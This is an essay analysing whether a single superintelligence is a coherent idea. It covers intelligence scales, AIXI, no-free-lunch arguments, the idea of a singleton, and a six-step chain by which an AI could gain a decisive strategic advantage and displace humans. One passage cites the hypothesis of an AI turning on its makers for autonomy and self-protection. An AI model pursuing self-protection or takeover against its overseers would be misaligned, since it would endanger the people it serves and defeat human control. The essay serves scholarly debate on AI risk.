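# Whether a single superintelligence is a coherent idea, and whether one could absorb or eliminate other life

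## The claims in dispute and the terms they use

A superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) system that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have discussed the possibility since the late 1950s, and the idea of a single, central machine is almost as old.

Some writers think the idea of a single superintelligent being makes no sense, either because intelligence has no single scale with a top, or because it always belongs to groups, as James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas have argued. Others take the idea seriously and fear that one capable system could outcompete, absorb or destroy every other agent, including humans, and perhaps the rest of the living world too.

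The idea of a single superintelligence could be incoherent and many AI systems could still displace people, so these positions are not exact opposites.

### Where the idea came from

The argument goes back to the British statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he reasoned that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow in which machines took over all the problems of science and technology. He named two possible outcomes, utopia and the extermination of the human race.

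Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) considered what would count as one machine. He thought it would be efficient for intelligent machines to communicate and act together, and that they would do this far better than human committees, which depend on slow speech. If they communicated closely enough, he wrote, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". He still wanted only one, controlled by the United Nations, because separate machines might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he presumed that the machines would decide to connect themselves into one. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

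Later writers quote the version in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

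The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge thought Good had stopped short of the disturbing part. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he argued that a machine of this sort would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, and he listed human extinction among the possible results. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He described four routes to it: AI, computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

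Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A weakly superhuman mind is equivalent to a human mind but runs very fast. A strongly superhuman mind is qualitatively better, and he doubted that speed alone could produce one, since a dog's mind might never reach a human insight even after a thousand years of thought.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar line in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and added a third form. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises his scheme:

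- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It does best on problems that people can split into parts and work on side by side.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all.

Bostrom held that the three forms of superintelligence differ in what they can do directly, but that they have the same indirect reach because each could eventually build the others. One of the three, collective superintelligence, consists of many minds by definition. The objection that real intelligence is collective therefore applies to a particular picture of superintelligence, and Bostrom's account already includes another. Whether a collective has an advantage that a single fast mind lacks is a separate question. The guide suggests that a fast enough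 single system could do anything a comparable collective could. It raises the diversity of knowledge within groups as a possible exception, but replies that one fast system could take varied approaches at different times.

### One mind, one agent, one world order

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as a typical person across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. This is a much higher standard than Good's, because he compared his machine with one person at a time.

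Both definitions follow Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind. To illustrate the standard for ASI, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spending ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. An ASI would reliably outperform that group in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. They treat intelligence as a continuum and use the Legg–Hutter score as a reference point. This formal measure averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks, giving simpler tasks more weight.

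An instance is one running copy of an AI model, with its own inputs and working memory. Today's chatbots already run as many instances at once, and Genewein and colleagues say that a single ASI might consist of millions of them. They set the threshold for ASI at the level of large expert groups, partly to avoid having to define exactly where an individual ends and a collective begins.

By "a single superintelligence", people might mean a single mind, with one stream of thought and one memory. They might also mean a single agent made of many instances that carry out one plan, whether or not those instances form one mind. Vinge expected something in between. He thought a strongly superhuman intelligence would probably be a society of competent parts that could copy themselves and merge as the work required.

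*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain. A superintelligent machine could fill the role, but so could a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a moral code that everyone follows and enforces on everyone else. A singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with goals of their own, as a liberal state does. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach, but many singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect one another.

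Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Someone could agree with him and still expect that no machine will rule anyone or consume the biosphere. Evidence that the world is becoming more centralised is therefore weak evidence for the displacement scenario.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder take control of the world against all opposition. Commenters on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) disagreed about whether the first American atomic bombs were an example. One suggested that they might have let the United States dominate the world had it struck Soviet cities at once. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its army and territory and most of its manufacturing in 1941–42, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. According to the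 EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have conquered the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today, and dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it.

### What "incoherent" can mean

A critic who calls the idea of a single superintelligence incoherent might mean that it contradicts itself, like the idea of a largest whole number, in which case no engineering could make it real. The critic might instead mean that the idea is too ill-defined for anyone to tell whether a given system fits it. Some people also use "incoherent" for an idea they find clear but think very unlikely to come true, though it is a poor word for that complaint.

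Few published objections try to prove a contradiction in the idea of superintelligence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) describes two common strategies in earlier replies to the intelligence explosion. Some critics question whether the concept of general intelligence is cogent or applies to machines, and others deny that machines will reach human level any time soon. Thorstad himself grants the concept for the sake of argument, but argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect machine intelligence to keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. He says his argument does not show that the explosion is physically impossible.

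A contradiction in the idea of a superintelligence would rule out the displacement scenario, but that charge is easiest to make against a godlike version that few careful writers defend. Genewein and colleagues say that an ASI would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and that physical and computational limits would bind it like anything else.

Vagueness about intelligence weakens these arguments less than it first seems to. Thorstad allows that one might restate the argument for an intelligence explosion without the concept of general intelligence. The displacement scenario looks even easier to restate, because it depends on particular abilities, such as running factories or defeating rivals, that can be examined separately. A system could be good at those without being at the top of any universal scale.

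Thorstad argues that a fast, sustained intelligence explosion is improbable, but his argument is compatible with slower progress to ASI. Slower progress would leave most of the danger in place, although rivals would have longer to respond.

### The displacement scenario, link by link

In its full form, the claim that one system could absorb or eliminate other life needs all of the following to hold.

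1. Such a system is possible. Some physical machine, or some network of them, can reach ASI.
2. It acts as one. Its instances follow a common plan and do not end up bargaining, competing or drifting apart.
3. It has a motive. Its goals go better with others gone, or with their land, energy and matter in its own hands. Hatred is unnecessary, since people displace wildlife without any.
4. It can do without people. Mines, power stations and chip factories keep working with nobody alive to run them, a condition for which Ajeya Cotra uses the term self-sufficient AI.
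5. It outgrows its rivals. Governments, firms and other AI systems fail either to match it or to stop it, which gives it a decisive strategic advantage.
6. It can physically carry the thing out, with enough energy, machinery and time to convert or ruin the places where other things live.

A chain like this is less likely to hold than it seems when told as a story. If a reader gives each of the six links an 80 per cent chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has about a 26 per cent chance. At 50 per cent for each link, it has less than a 2 per cent chance. Each estimate has to assume the earlier links because the links support one another. For example, a system with a long lead over its rivals would also have more time to build its own factories. Multiplying six separate guesses as if they were unrelated would make the scenario look less likely than it is.

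Many bad outcomes need only part of the chain. Takeover without extinction does not need the fourth link, since a ruling system could keep people alive to do the work it cannot yet do, and it does not need the sixth in full strength. A catastrophe can also happen without a takeover. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, introduced the term major strategic advantage for an advantage large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, and gave the example of an AI that acts too early and kills hundreds of millions of people. Such a system would not have to outgrow every rival or survive its own attack. Sotala adds that an AI might turn on its makers without trying to rule the world, for instance to gain some autonomy and protect itself against more powerful AIs.

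Displacement by many systems does not require the second link, and it changes the fifth. Genewein and colleagues sketch one possible AI society as a "super-collective" of similar instances that share knowledge continuously, and another as a shifting market of very diverse systems. In such a market, people could lose land, energy and influence to the market as a whole without any single system beating all the others or any participant intending it. An argument that intelligence is always collective does not rule this out.

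The sixth link also depends on what "life" includes. It gets much harder to satisfy as the task changes from removing rival AI systems to removing humans to removing all bacteria.

### AI in late 2026, and what the evidence can settle

Genewein and colleagues judge that no existing system meets the definition of AGI given above. They describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. Their examples from 2026 include a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch, many in a form that a computer can check. They also report that AI systems moved a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and that AI found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. Several of these results rest on the developers' own reports.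 Rapid growth in effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, underlies these results. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it increases roughly tenfold a year, as hardware improves about 1.5 times, spending grows about 2.5 times and algorithms become about 3 times more efficient. All three estimates are uncertain, and the report does not claim that capabilities must rise at the same rate.

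No single kind of evidence covers the whole chain of claims. Philosophical and formal argument can show whether a definition is consistent, but not whether anyone will build what it describes. Experiments and incidents show what today's systems do in particular set-ups, including whether their instances cooperate. These are the only direct observations, and they concern systems that fall short of ASI. We can use theories of motive to work out what an agent with given goals would have reason to do, but not which goals a future system will have.

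Biology and history provide real cases of one kind of thing displacing another, and show the conditions under which it happened, but these cases are hard to apply to a superintelligence. Bostrom extrapolates from hunter-gatherer bands through city-states and nations to an eventual singleton, but this trend comes from one species on one planet, and the same history includes many empires that broke up. Industrial data are good evidence of how much AI now depends on human labour and supply chains, but much weaker evidence of how long that dependence will last.

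Growth models are useful for making assumptions explicit and showing what follows from them, but their outputs are not observations. Thorstad recalls a well-known 1960 model in which the world's population would become infinite by 2026 if it kept growing as it had been. Physical calculations are firmer, and can put limits on how fast any system, however intelligent, could convert matter or heat a planet. Even so, no system may ever have the means or motive to carry out a process that physics permits.

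## Philosophical and formal arguments: can one system be more intelligent than all others?

Critics of superintelligence often deny that intelligence can be measured on a single scale, like height, on which one system could rank above all others. Some of them conclude that the phrase "smarter than humans" means nothing.

### The case against a single scale

The writer Kevin Kelly took this view in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, where he makes five claims:

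1. Intelligence has many dimensions, so calling anything "smarter than humans" means nothing.
2. No mind is general-purpose, whether it belongs to a human or to an AI.
3. Cost will limit attempts to reproduce human thinking in other materials.
4. No dimension of intelligence is infinite.
5. Intelligence is only one of the things that progress depends on.

Kelly compares the usual picture of intelligence with the old ladder of evolution, which put fish below reptiles and reptiles below mammals. He regards both ladders as unscientific. Nobody has evidence for ranking a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any human's ability, although its mind is weaker than ours in other ways.

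His first claim does not fit well with a prediction later in the essay, where he expects AIs to exceed people in many dimensions but says that "no one entity will do all we do better". That prediction could turn out to be false, so it must be meaningful. An entity that did everything better than people would deserve to be called superhuman, even if intelligence has no single scale. This leaves Kelly with a claim about which minds engineers can build.

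Kelly supports this claim by pointing to industrial machines. As a class they can outrun, outlift and outcut any human, but no one machine beats an average person at everything he or she does. However, one owner can buy all of those machines, and one AI system could call on a different specialised program for each task. Kelly ends by saying that he could be wrong, and that the chance of some kind of AI singularity is small but greater than zero.

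Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give a more careful version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The number of possible goals and environments is huge, so anyone who wants a single score has to choose which types of task to include, how much each one counts, and how to combine the results. Nothing settles those choices, so a system might score 3.56 on one reasonable model and very differently on another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel still accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure, so some comparisons hold across different measures.

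Intelligence tests do not solve the problem. People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, a pattern that psychologists call the g-factor. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) review theories ranging from Spearman's single general ability to Guilford's 120 separate categories, and describe a popular compromise with the g-factor at the top of a hierarchy of more specialised abilities. But a correlation found among people need not hold for machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, and that this doesn't show they can cope with most real situations.

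They call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns unfamiliar to us, sometimes within one field. An image classifier can be excellent overall and still mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to see. Experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that these classifiers respond consistently to real features of the image that people cannot detect, which counts against some critics' view that such mistakes prove the machine understands nothing. Optical illusions fool humans too, and we don't conclude from this that humans lack general intelligence.

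Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as human and machine minds have different architectures. They therefore think a general superintelligence is much less likely than what the philosopher Susan Schneider calls hyperintelligence, a broader category that includes systems with superhuman strengths and subhuman gaps. The difference in architecture is only moderate evidence for this forecast. It makes gaps likely, but it is no reason to think engineers could not close the ones that matter.

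*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) traces many disputes of this kind to two views. Realists hold that a single computational process constitutes intelligence in every system, that science can discover it, and that we can rank systems by how well they approximate it. Pluralists deny all three claims. They point to desert ants, which find their way home across featureless ground by keeping track of distance and direction, a method that would fail badly in a forest full of obstacles. Realists can reply that ants and humans solve the same path-planning problem in different ways, but pluralists think "path planning" is a description that human observers impose on the ants.

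A researcher can mix these views, for example by believing in a universal process but testing each ability separately because no universal test is available yet. When language models improve smoothly as they get bigger, realists see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see developers getting better at tests they chose themselves.

Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of pluralism. If every strategy that keeps a species alive counts as intelligence, the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that pluralists would do better to study other properties, including how dangerous one agent is to another, which is close to what the displacement scenario is about.

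### Dominance without a single scale

Dominance means being at least as good as a rival on every relevant ability and better on at least one. It does not require anyone to combine the abilities into one number. Suppose that three agents have these scores out of 100:

| Ability | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 95 | 50 | 96 |
| Designing machines | 90 | 55 | 91 |
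| Persuading people | 60 | 65 | 70 |
| Handling objects | 20 | 80 | 85 |

Neither A nor B dominates the other. If all four abilities count equally, A averages 66.3 and B averages 62.5, so A looks more intelligent. If handling objects counts for half and the other three abilities share the rest equally, A falls to 50.8 and B rises to 68.3. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about this pair, because the ranking depends on weights that nobody can justify.

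C dominates B, and no choice of positive weights can reverse their order, because every term in C's total is larger. The abilities do not even need a common unit. One could measure theorems by the number proved and handling by the seconds taken, and the comparison would come out the same. C also dominates A. It would still be ahead if A and B formed a team and gave each task to whichever of them was better at it, because the team's scores would be 95, 90, 65 and 80. (A group may sometimes do better than its best member, which is one reason why some writers think that intelligence is social.)

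Uneven ability makes dominance harder but does not rule it out. C is uneven too, with scores from 70 to 96, but it still dominates because even its weakest scores are above everyone else's.

The length of the list of abilities matters more. If a machine had a 90 per cent chance of matching people on any given ability, and those chances were independent, it would have a 12 per cent chance of matching them on all of 20 abilities and about 1 chance in 38,000 on all of 100. The argument this gives against dominance depends mostly on the assumption of independence. Extra computing power or better training methods can raise many scores at once, so the true chance would be higher, possibly much higher.

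A critic can also keep adding abilities to the list. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention that humans cannot detect electrical fields in water or communicate with dolphins by echolocation. A superintelligence that remembered acorns less well than a squirrel would not dominate squirrels on the full list. Humans do not dominate them either, yet humans cut down their forests. Dominance in every ability that anyone can name is therefore unlikely, but displacement does not require it. Displacement depends on the abilities that decide a contest over resources, such as research, manufacturing, planning and persuasion.

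Even dominance on the right list of abilities is not enough to displace anyone. A person who was slightly better than each of her neighbours at everything could not overpower her city. Ability scores leave out how many are on each side, and what weapons and wealth they have. The scores also don't show what happens when a system is weak at one thing it badly needs. Chilson and Schwitzgebel name manual dexterity as an area where machines still struggle, and a system with that weakness would have to rely on human hands.

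### The Legg–Hutter score and AIXI

Legg and Hutter tried to build the single scale that the critics say is impossible. After comparing psychologists' definitions, they settled on intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Chilson and Schwitzgebel start from almost the same definition and reach the opposite conclusion, so the dispute is mostly about how to weight the environments. The Legg–Hutter score weights them by simplicity:

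Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with the sum running over every environment μ in the set E.

- π (pi) is the agent, written as a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. E is the set of all computable environments, meaning those that a computer program could in principle simulate.
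- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. Later rewards usually count for less than early ones.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score, which lies between 0 and 1.

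An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. The simpler environment therefore counts as much as 1,024 of the more complex ones. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their effort to tie intelligence to performance across many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. It is hard to see why the environments that matter most to people should be the simple ones.

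AIXI is the ideal agent that gets the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in, with simpler ones more probable. After each observation, it raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted well and lowers the rest. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward across all the hypotheses. AIXI gets the highest score by construction, because its starting probabilities are the same as the weights in the score.

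Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs. No general procedure can find the shortest program for a given environment, and no method can always tell which programs run for ever. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) describe the universal intelligence score as only asymptotically computable: more computation can bring an estimate closer to the true value, but the computation never finishes. Practical tests therefore have to approximate the score. Genewein and colleagues add that brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing computing power for steady gains in intelligence.

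They also point out that AIXI is not computable, so it falls outside its own set of hypotheses. It therefore cannot represent itself as part of the world or recognise another AIXI as a rival, which matters for any contest between agents. Meulemans and colleagues (2025) extend the theory to deal with both problems, but the original version describes an agent in a world where it has no equals.

A high score also does not guarantee success in one particular world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a self-driving car. Google's car already has extensive knowledge of roads on Earth, while AIXI starts with none, so a passenger should prefer Google's system even though AIXI would do better across environments unrelated to driving.

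### How much depends on the reference machine

The complexity of an environment depends on the machine that runs the programs, just as the length of an instruction depends on the language it is written in. Theorists used to consider this a minor problem because any universal machine can simulate any other with a fixed translation program. Changing the machine therefore alters every complexity by at most a constant, and for pure prediction it adds only a limited number of errors.

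Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that no such guarantee holds for an agent that acts. They start with any computable policy, however foolish, and add a trap environment that looks completely normal while the agent follows that policy but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. Then they choose starting probabilities that make the trap very likely.

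Suppose that AIXI initially assigns ten times as much probability to the trap as to the ordinary mixture of environments. While it follows the policy, the two look identical, so no observation can lower the probability it assigns to the trap. If it departs from the policy, it can expect a reward of at most 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. It will therefore keep following the policy as long as it expects to earn more than 0.1 that way, whereas a sensible agent would try something else to find out whether the trap is real.

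With a suitable change of reference machine, AIXI's Legg–Hutter intelligence score is close to the minimum, and any computable policy can score close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter call this measure of intelligence "entirely subjective".

These machines are contrived. In a related construction, the shortest program on the machine is longer than the agent's lifetime, and Leike and Hutter call the choice unnatural. Yet nobody has found a rule that picks out the natural machines. Leike's later *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers requiring a short translation program between the chosen machine and a standard one, but someone would still have to choose the standard. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and suggest training systems on as much data from interesting sources as possible instead of looking for a perfect machine.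 The score therefore shows that someone can define a single scale of intelligence without contradiction, but not that it is the only such scale or that it tracks what people care about.

Leike and Hutter also prove that every policy is Pareto optimal across all computable environments. This means that no other policy dominates it by doing at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This is true because whenever two agents behave differently, some possible environment rewards one forever for what it did and punishes the other. For example, a brilliant chess player who plays to win would do worse than a poor player in an environment that rewards losing.

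The charge of incoherence is correct if a superintelligence must dominate its rivals in every computable environment, because such an agent is logically impossible. But no human dominates a thermostat by that standard either, so people who worry about superintelligence must mean something else. A useful claim about dominance has to exclude environments that reward arbitrary behaviour and specify a more limited set of tasks.

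### What a superintelligence would have to beat

Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to be superhuman on virtually all tasks of human interest, which excludes AlphaFold and AlphaGo because each is superhuman in only one domain. The expert groups that the ASI has to outperform, as described earlier, are limited to the technology of 2010.

Fixing the date at 2010 keeps a standard based on human performance from rising as people's tools improve. Without a fixed date, humans could even match an ASI on any task by building an ASI and asking it for the answer. The authors think experts with 2010 technology and ten years could not do that. The fixed date also answers one of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaints, that people move the standard of human-level intelligence whenever a machine reaches it.

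The authors considered a different test, which counts a system as an ASI if adding a large group of humans to it makes almost no difference to its performance. This would set the bar higher, perhaps much higher, because people might use AI to improve their own abilities for a long time. The authors kept the comparison with experts.

No one could run either test in full. Nobody will assign 20,000 experts to a problem for a decade just to compare them with a machine, let alone do so for virtually all tasks. People would have to judge from partial evidence, and they might reasonably disagree for years about whether a system had passed. Still, the definition is clear enough to exclude many systems, and a future system could fit it beyond serious doubt. The definition is openly human-centred, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider a fault in a theory of intelligence in general, but this is much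 less of a fault if the question is whether a machine could outdo humans.

An ASI in this sense would still have limits. Genewein and colleagues list several kinds:

- Physics limits how fast signals can travel, how much information a finite region can hold, and how fast a computer can run. It also sets a minimum energy for erasing a piece of information.
- Some experiments take as long as they take. An ASI that could not simulate a living organism or an economy accurately enough would have to wait and watch the real one.
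- Building things takes time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter that are logically possible cannot exist physically.
- Measurements are never perfectly precise, so some systems will remain hard to predict or control.
- Some problems need impractical amounts of computation in the worst case, though approximate answers are often good enough. Others have no general solution at all.

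Kelly makes much the same point when he criticizes "thinkism", his name for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and that many biology experiments can go no faster than a cell's metabolism. Genewein and colleagues agree that no machine will solve every problem quickly. But Kelly asks why humans could not already be at or near the maximum of intelligence, while Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human ability, especially once many systems work together.

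None of these limits protects humans in particular. The speed of light and the pace of cell division constrain us too, and a limit that applies to every competitor does not stop one from being ahead of the rest. The list is also little help in making specific predictions. Genewein and colleagues admit that it cannot be used to determine whether an ASI could cure ageing or restore the climate to its pre-industrial state.

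### No free lunch

Some critics think that mathematics rules out a general superintelligence. They appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns a searcher who has a finite set of possible solutions, each with one of a finite set of values. The searcher tests solutions one at a time, never tests the same one twice, and sees only the values of those already tested. Then, for any two search algorithms a₁ and a₂,

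Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂), with both sums running over every possible function f.

Here f is an assignment of values to solutions, m is the number of tests, and P is the probability that the algorithm obtains the sequence of values d. In words, if every possible problem counts equally, all search algorithms have the same average performance, so an algorithm that does better than another on some problems must do worse on others.

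In a small example, three boxes each contain a 0 or a 1, and a searcher wants to find a 1. There are eight possible arrangements, and whichever box the searcher opens first holds a 1 in four of them. If it holds a 0, each unopened box holds a 1 in two of the four remaining arrangements. The searcher has learned nothing about which box to open next, so no strategy can beat any other on average.

Now suppose that the values never fall from left to right. Only four arrangements remain: 000, 001, 011 and 111. A searcher who opens the right-hand box first finds a 1 in three cases out of four, while one who starts on the left finds a 1 in only one case out of four. When the world has some regularity, one algorithm can be better than another.

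In The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel draws on the No Free Lunch theorem to argue against superintelligence. He admits that the theorem covers all possible problems without weighing them by how likely they are, and he prefers not to rely on the proof. He instead proposes a broader "No Free Lunch principle", under which adapting any system to one task makes it worse at others. He asks the reader to imagine an organism that resists heat better than deep-vent bacteria, divides faster than other bacteria, and hunts better than a pack of orcas. We can define such a creature, but evolution cannot build it, and he thinks the same is true of a superintelligence.

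Hoel is right to be cautious about the proof. Averaging equally over all problems means averaging almost entirely over worlds with no pattern, where nobody could learn anything. With 100 boxes, for example, fewer than one arrangement in a thousand has a description even ten bits shorter than a plain list of the contents. A commenter on Hoel's essay notes that, despite the theorem, humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems in practice. If the theorem ruled out superintelligence, it would also rule out this advantage. The theorem does not apply to the Legg–Hutter score, which gives environments unequal weights.

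Hoel's broader principle should be taken more seriously, since trade-offs are real. He cites work by Julian Togelius, who found that no simple game-playing program did well across a range of computer games. But that evidence is now dated. Hoel wrote the essay in 2017, and in a later note he accepts that single AI agents can now do very well at multiple tasks. He expects to see human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime, though he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

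The commenter's best reply to him is that a trade-off applies only at the limit of what is possible, and humans may be far from that limit. The speed of light limits every vehicle, for example, yet machines travel far faster than people.

The outcome also depends on each competitor's resources. As a crude simplification, suppose that skill at a task equals the computing power devoted to it. A generalist that divides 1,000 units equally among four tasks has 250 for each, so it beats any specialist with 100 units at the specialist's own task but loses to one with 1,000. The trade-off applies in both cases. Hoel's principle therefore gives good reason to doubt that one system could outperform every possible rival with the same resources, but not to doubt that it could outperform rivals with far fewer.

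Software may also escape some of the trade-offs that bind organisms. An orca cannot turn into a bacterium, but an AI system could devote all 1,000 units to one task today and to a different one tomorrow. It would be at a disadvantage mainly when it had to do many tasks at once.

### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch is also sceptical, but unlike Kelly and Hoel, who think that no mind is truly general, he thinks that every human mind already is. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) argues that all thinking is a form of computation, and that any universal computer can carry out the computations of any other. Human brains can therefore think anything that an AGI can, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity". Technology can equalise speed and memory, because people could use the same hardware to speed up or extend their own thinking.

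Deutsch's argument also covers software. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that every thinking being creates new knowledge in fundamentally the same way, by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses. On this view, a machine could not have a higher kind of thought. In Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch considers the suggestion that aliens might understand something beyond quantum mechanics that we never could, just as we understand things that apes cannot. He answers that any special hardware needed for this would itself be a kind of computer, so an artificial device could work out the same signals and send them to the rest of the brain.

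A commenter in the LessWrong thread *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* objects that a truly universal computer has infinite memory, and no human does. The limit on how much a mind can hold then also limits which ideas it can hold at all. Kelly similarly objects that all computation is equivalent only if one ignores time. If a computer runs a program of a million billion steps in one second, a person working through it with a pencil at one step per second would need about 32 million years. The person can in principle do everything the computer can, but too slowly for the answer to be useful.

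Deutsch's argument may still be correct about which ideas a mind could reach with unlimited time and storage. If so, it counts against the view that humans could never understand a superintelligence. The outcome of a contest, however, depends on what each side can work out before the other acts.

Deutsch's view also allows for large differences in what minds achieve. Patel asks him about the 21 to 24 per cent of Americans who reach only the lowest level in a literacy survey and cannot, for example, add up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch replies that a gap affecting so many people must lie in their software, meaning their ideas, interests and culture, and that they could learn quantum computing if that changed. This seems optimistic, but if he is right, two universal minds with identical hardware can differ greatly in what they achieve over a whole lifetime, so machines could differ from people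 in knowledge as well as in speed and memory.

Deutsch could accept most of the advantages that Genewein and colleagues give for digital minds, because they don't require a new kind of thought. AI systems can think faster with more computing power, hold more in working memory, and read several books in seconds. People can copy an AI together with its memories, and the copies can share what they learn. Genewein and colleagues expect the gap between AIs and humans to widen as computers improve, because humans gain less from better computers than AIs do.

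Deutsch expects people to close the gap in speed and memory by improving their own minds. Patel doubts that brains can be expanded so easily, and his position is stronger for the near future, because nobody knows how to add memory to a brain as we routinely do to a computer. If brain upgrades arrived thirty years after fast AGI, they would come too late for anyone who had lost a contest in the meantime.

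Speed would help with some kinds of work much more than others. A mathematical proof needs little except thought, so a mind that ran 100 times faster might finish it in a hundredth of the time. A project that spends a fifth of its time waiting for cells to grow or concrete to set could go at most five times faster, even if the thinking took no time. This limit is the strongest point in Kelly's attack on thinkism. Still, a fivefold lead would be enough for dominance if the machine had no other weak points.

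Suppose an AI is no better than a good human expert except in speed, and its owner can run many copies. Ten thousand experts working for ten years put in 100,000 person-years. A thousand copies running at 100 times human speed could do the same amount of thinking in one year. That is a tenth of the experts' time, which is what Genewein and colleagues suggest for an ASI. The copies might coordinate badly, and the problem might need slow experiments, so they might not pass the test. But a purely quantitative advantage could plausibly be enough. Deutsch points out that each running copy needs hardware, and an AGI would have to share its own with the copies it made. Without copies, a single mind at 100 times human speed would need a thousand years for the same project.

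## Conceptual analysis: when do many copies count as one being?

A thousand fast copies of one AI might do as much thinking as all the researchers in a large field, but that does not make them one agent. They might work against each other, as people in large groups often do, and some writers expect advanced AI to remain many separate agents.

### The case that intelligence is plural

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, call the idea of one titanic mind "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption". Their argument is mainly historical. Primates became more intelligent as their social groups grew. Language let each generation build on what earlier ones knew, and writing, law and bureaucracy stored knowledge in institutions that outlast their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand how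 the accounts served the whole economy, so the accounting system was in a sense more intelligent than he was. Evans and colleagues conclude that every earlier "intelligence explosion" came from a new kind of group rather than from improvements to individual brains.

They think language models continue this history, because the models learn from the written record of human social life. They say even a single reasoning model works through hard problems by producing something like a debate. They expect the next explosion to involve eight billion people and hundreds of billions of AI agents, eventually trillions, with intelligence "growing like a city". They would therefore put as much effort into courts, markets and checks and balances for AI agents as into the agents themselves. They worry that fear of a single machine will lead to policies against a technology that may never exist.

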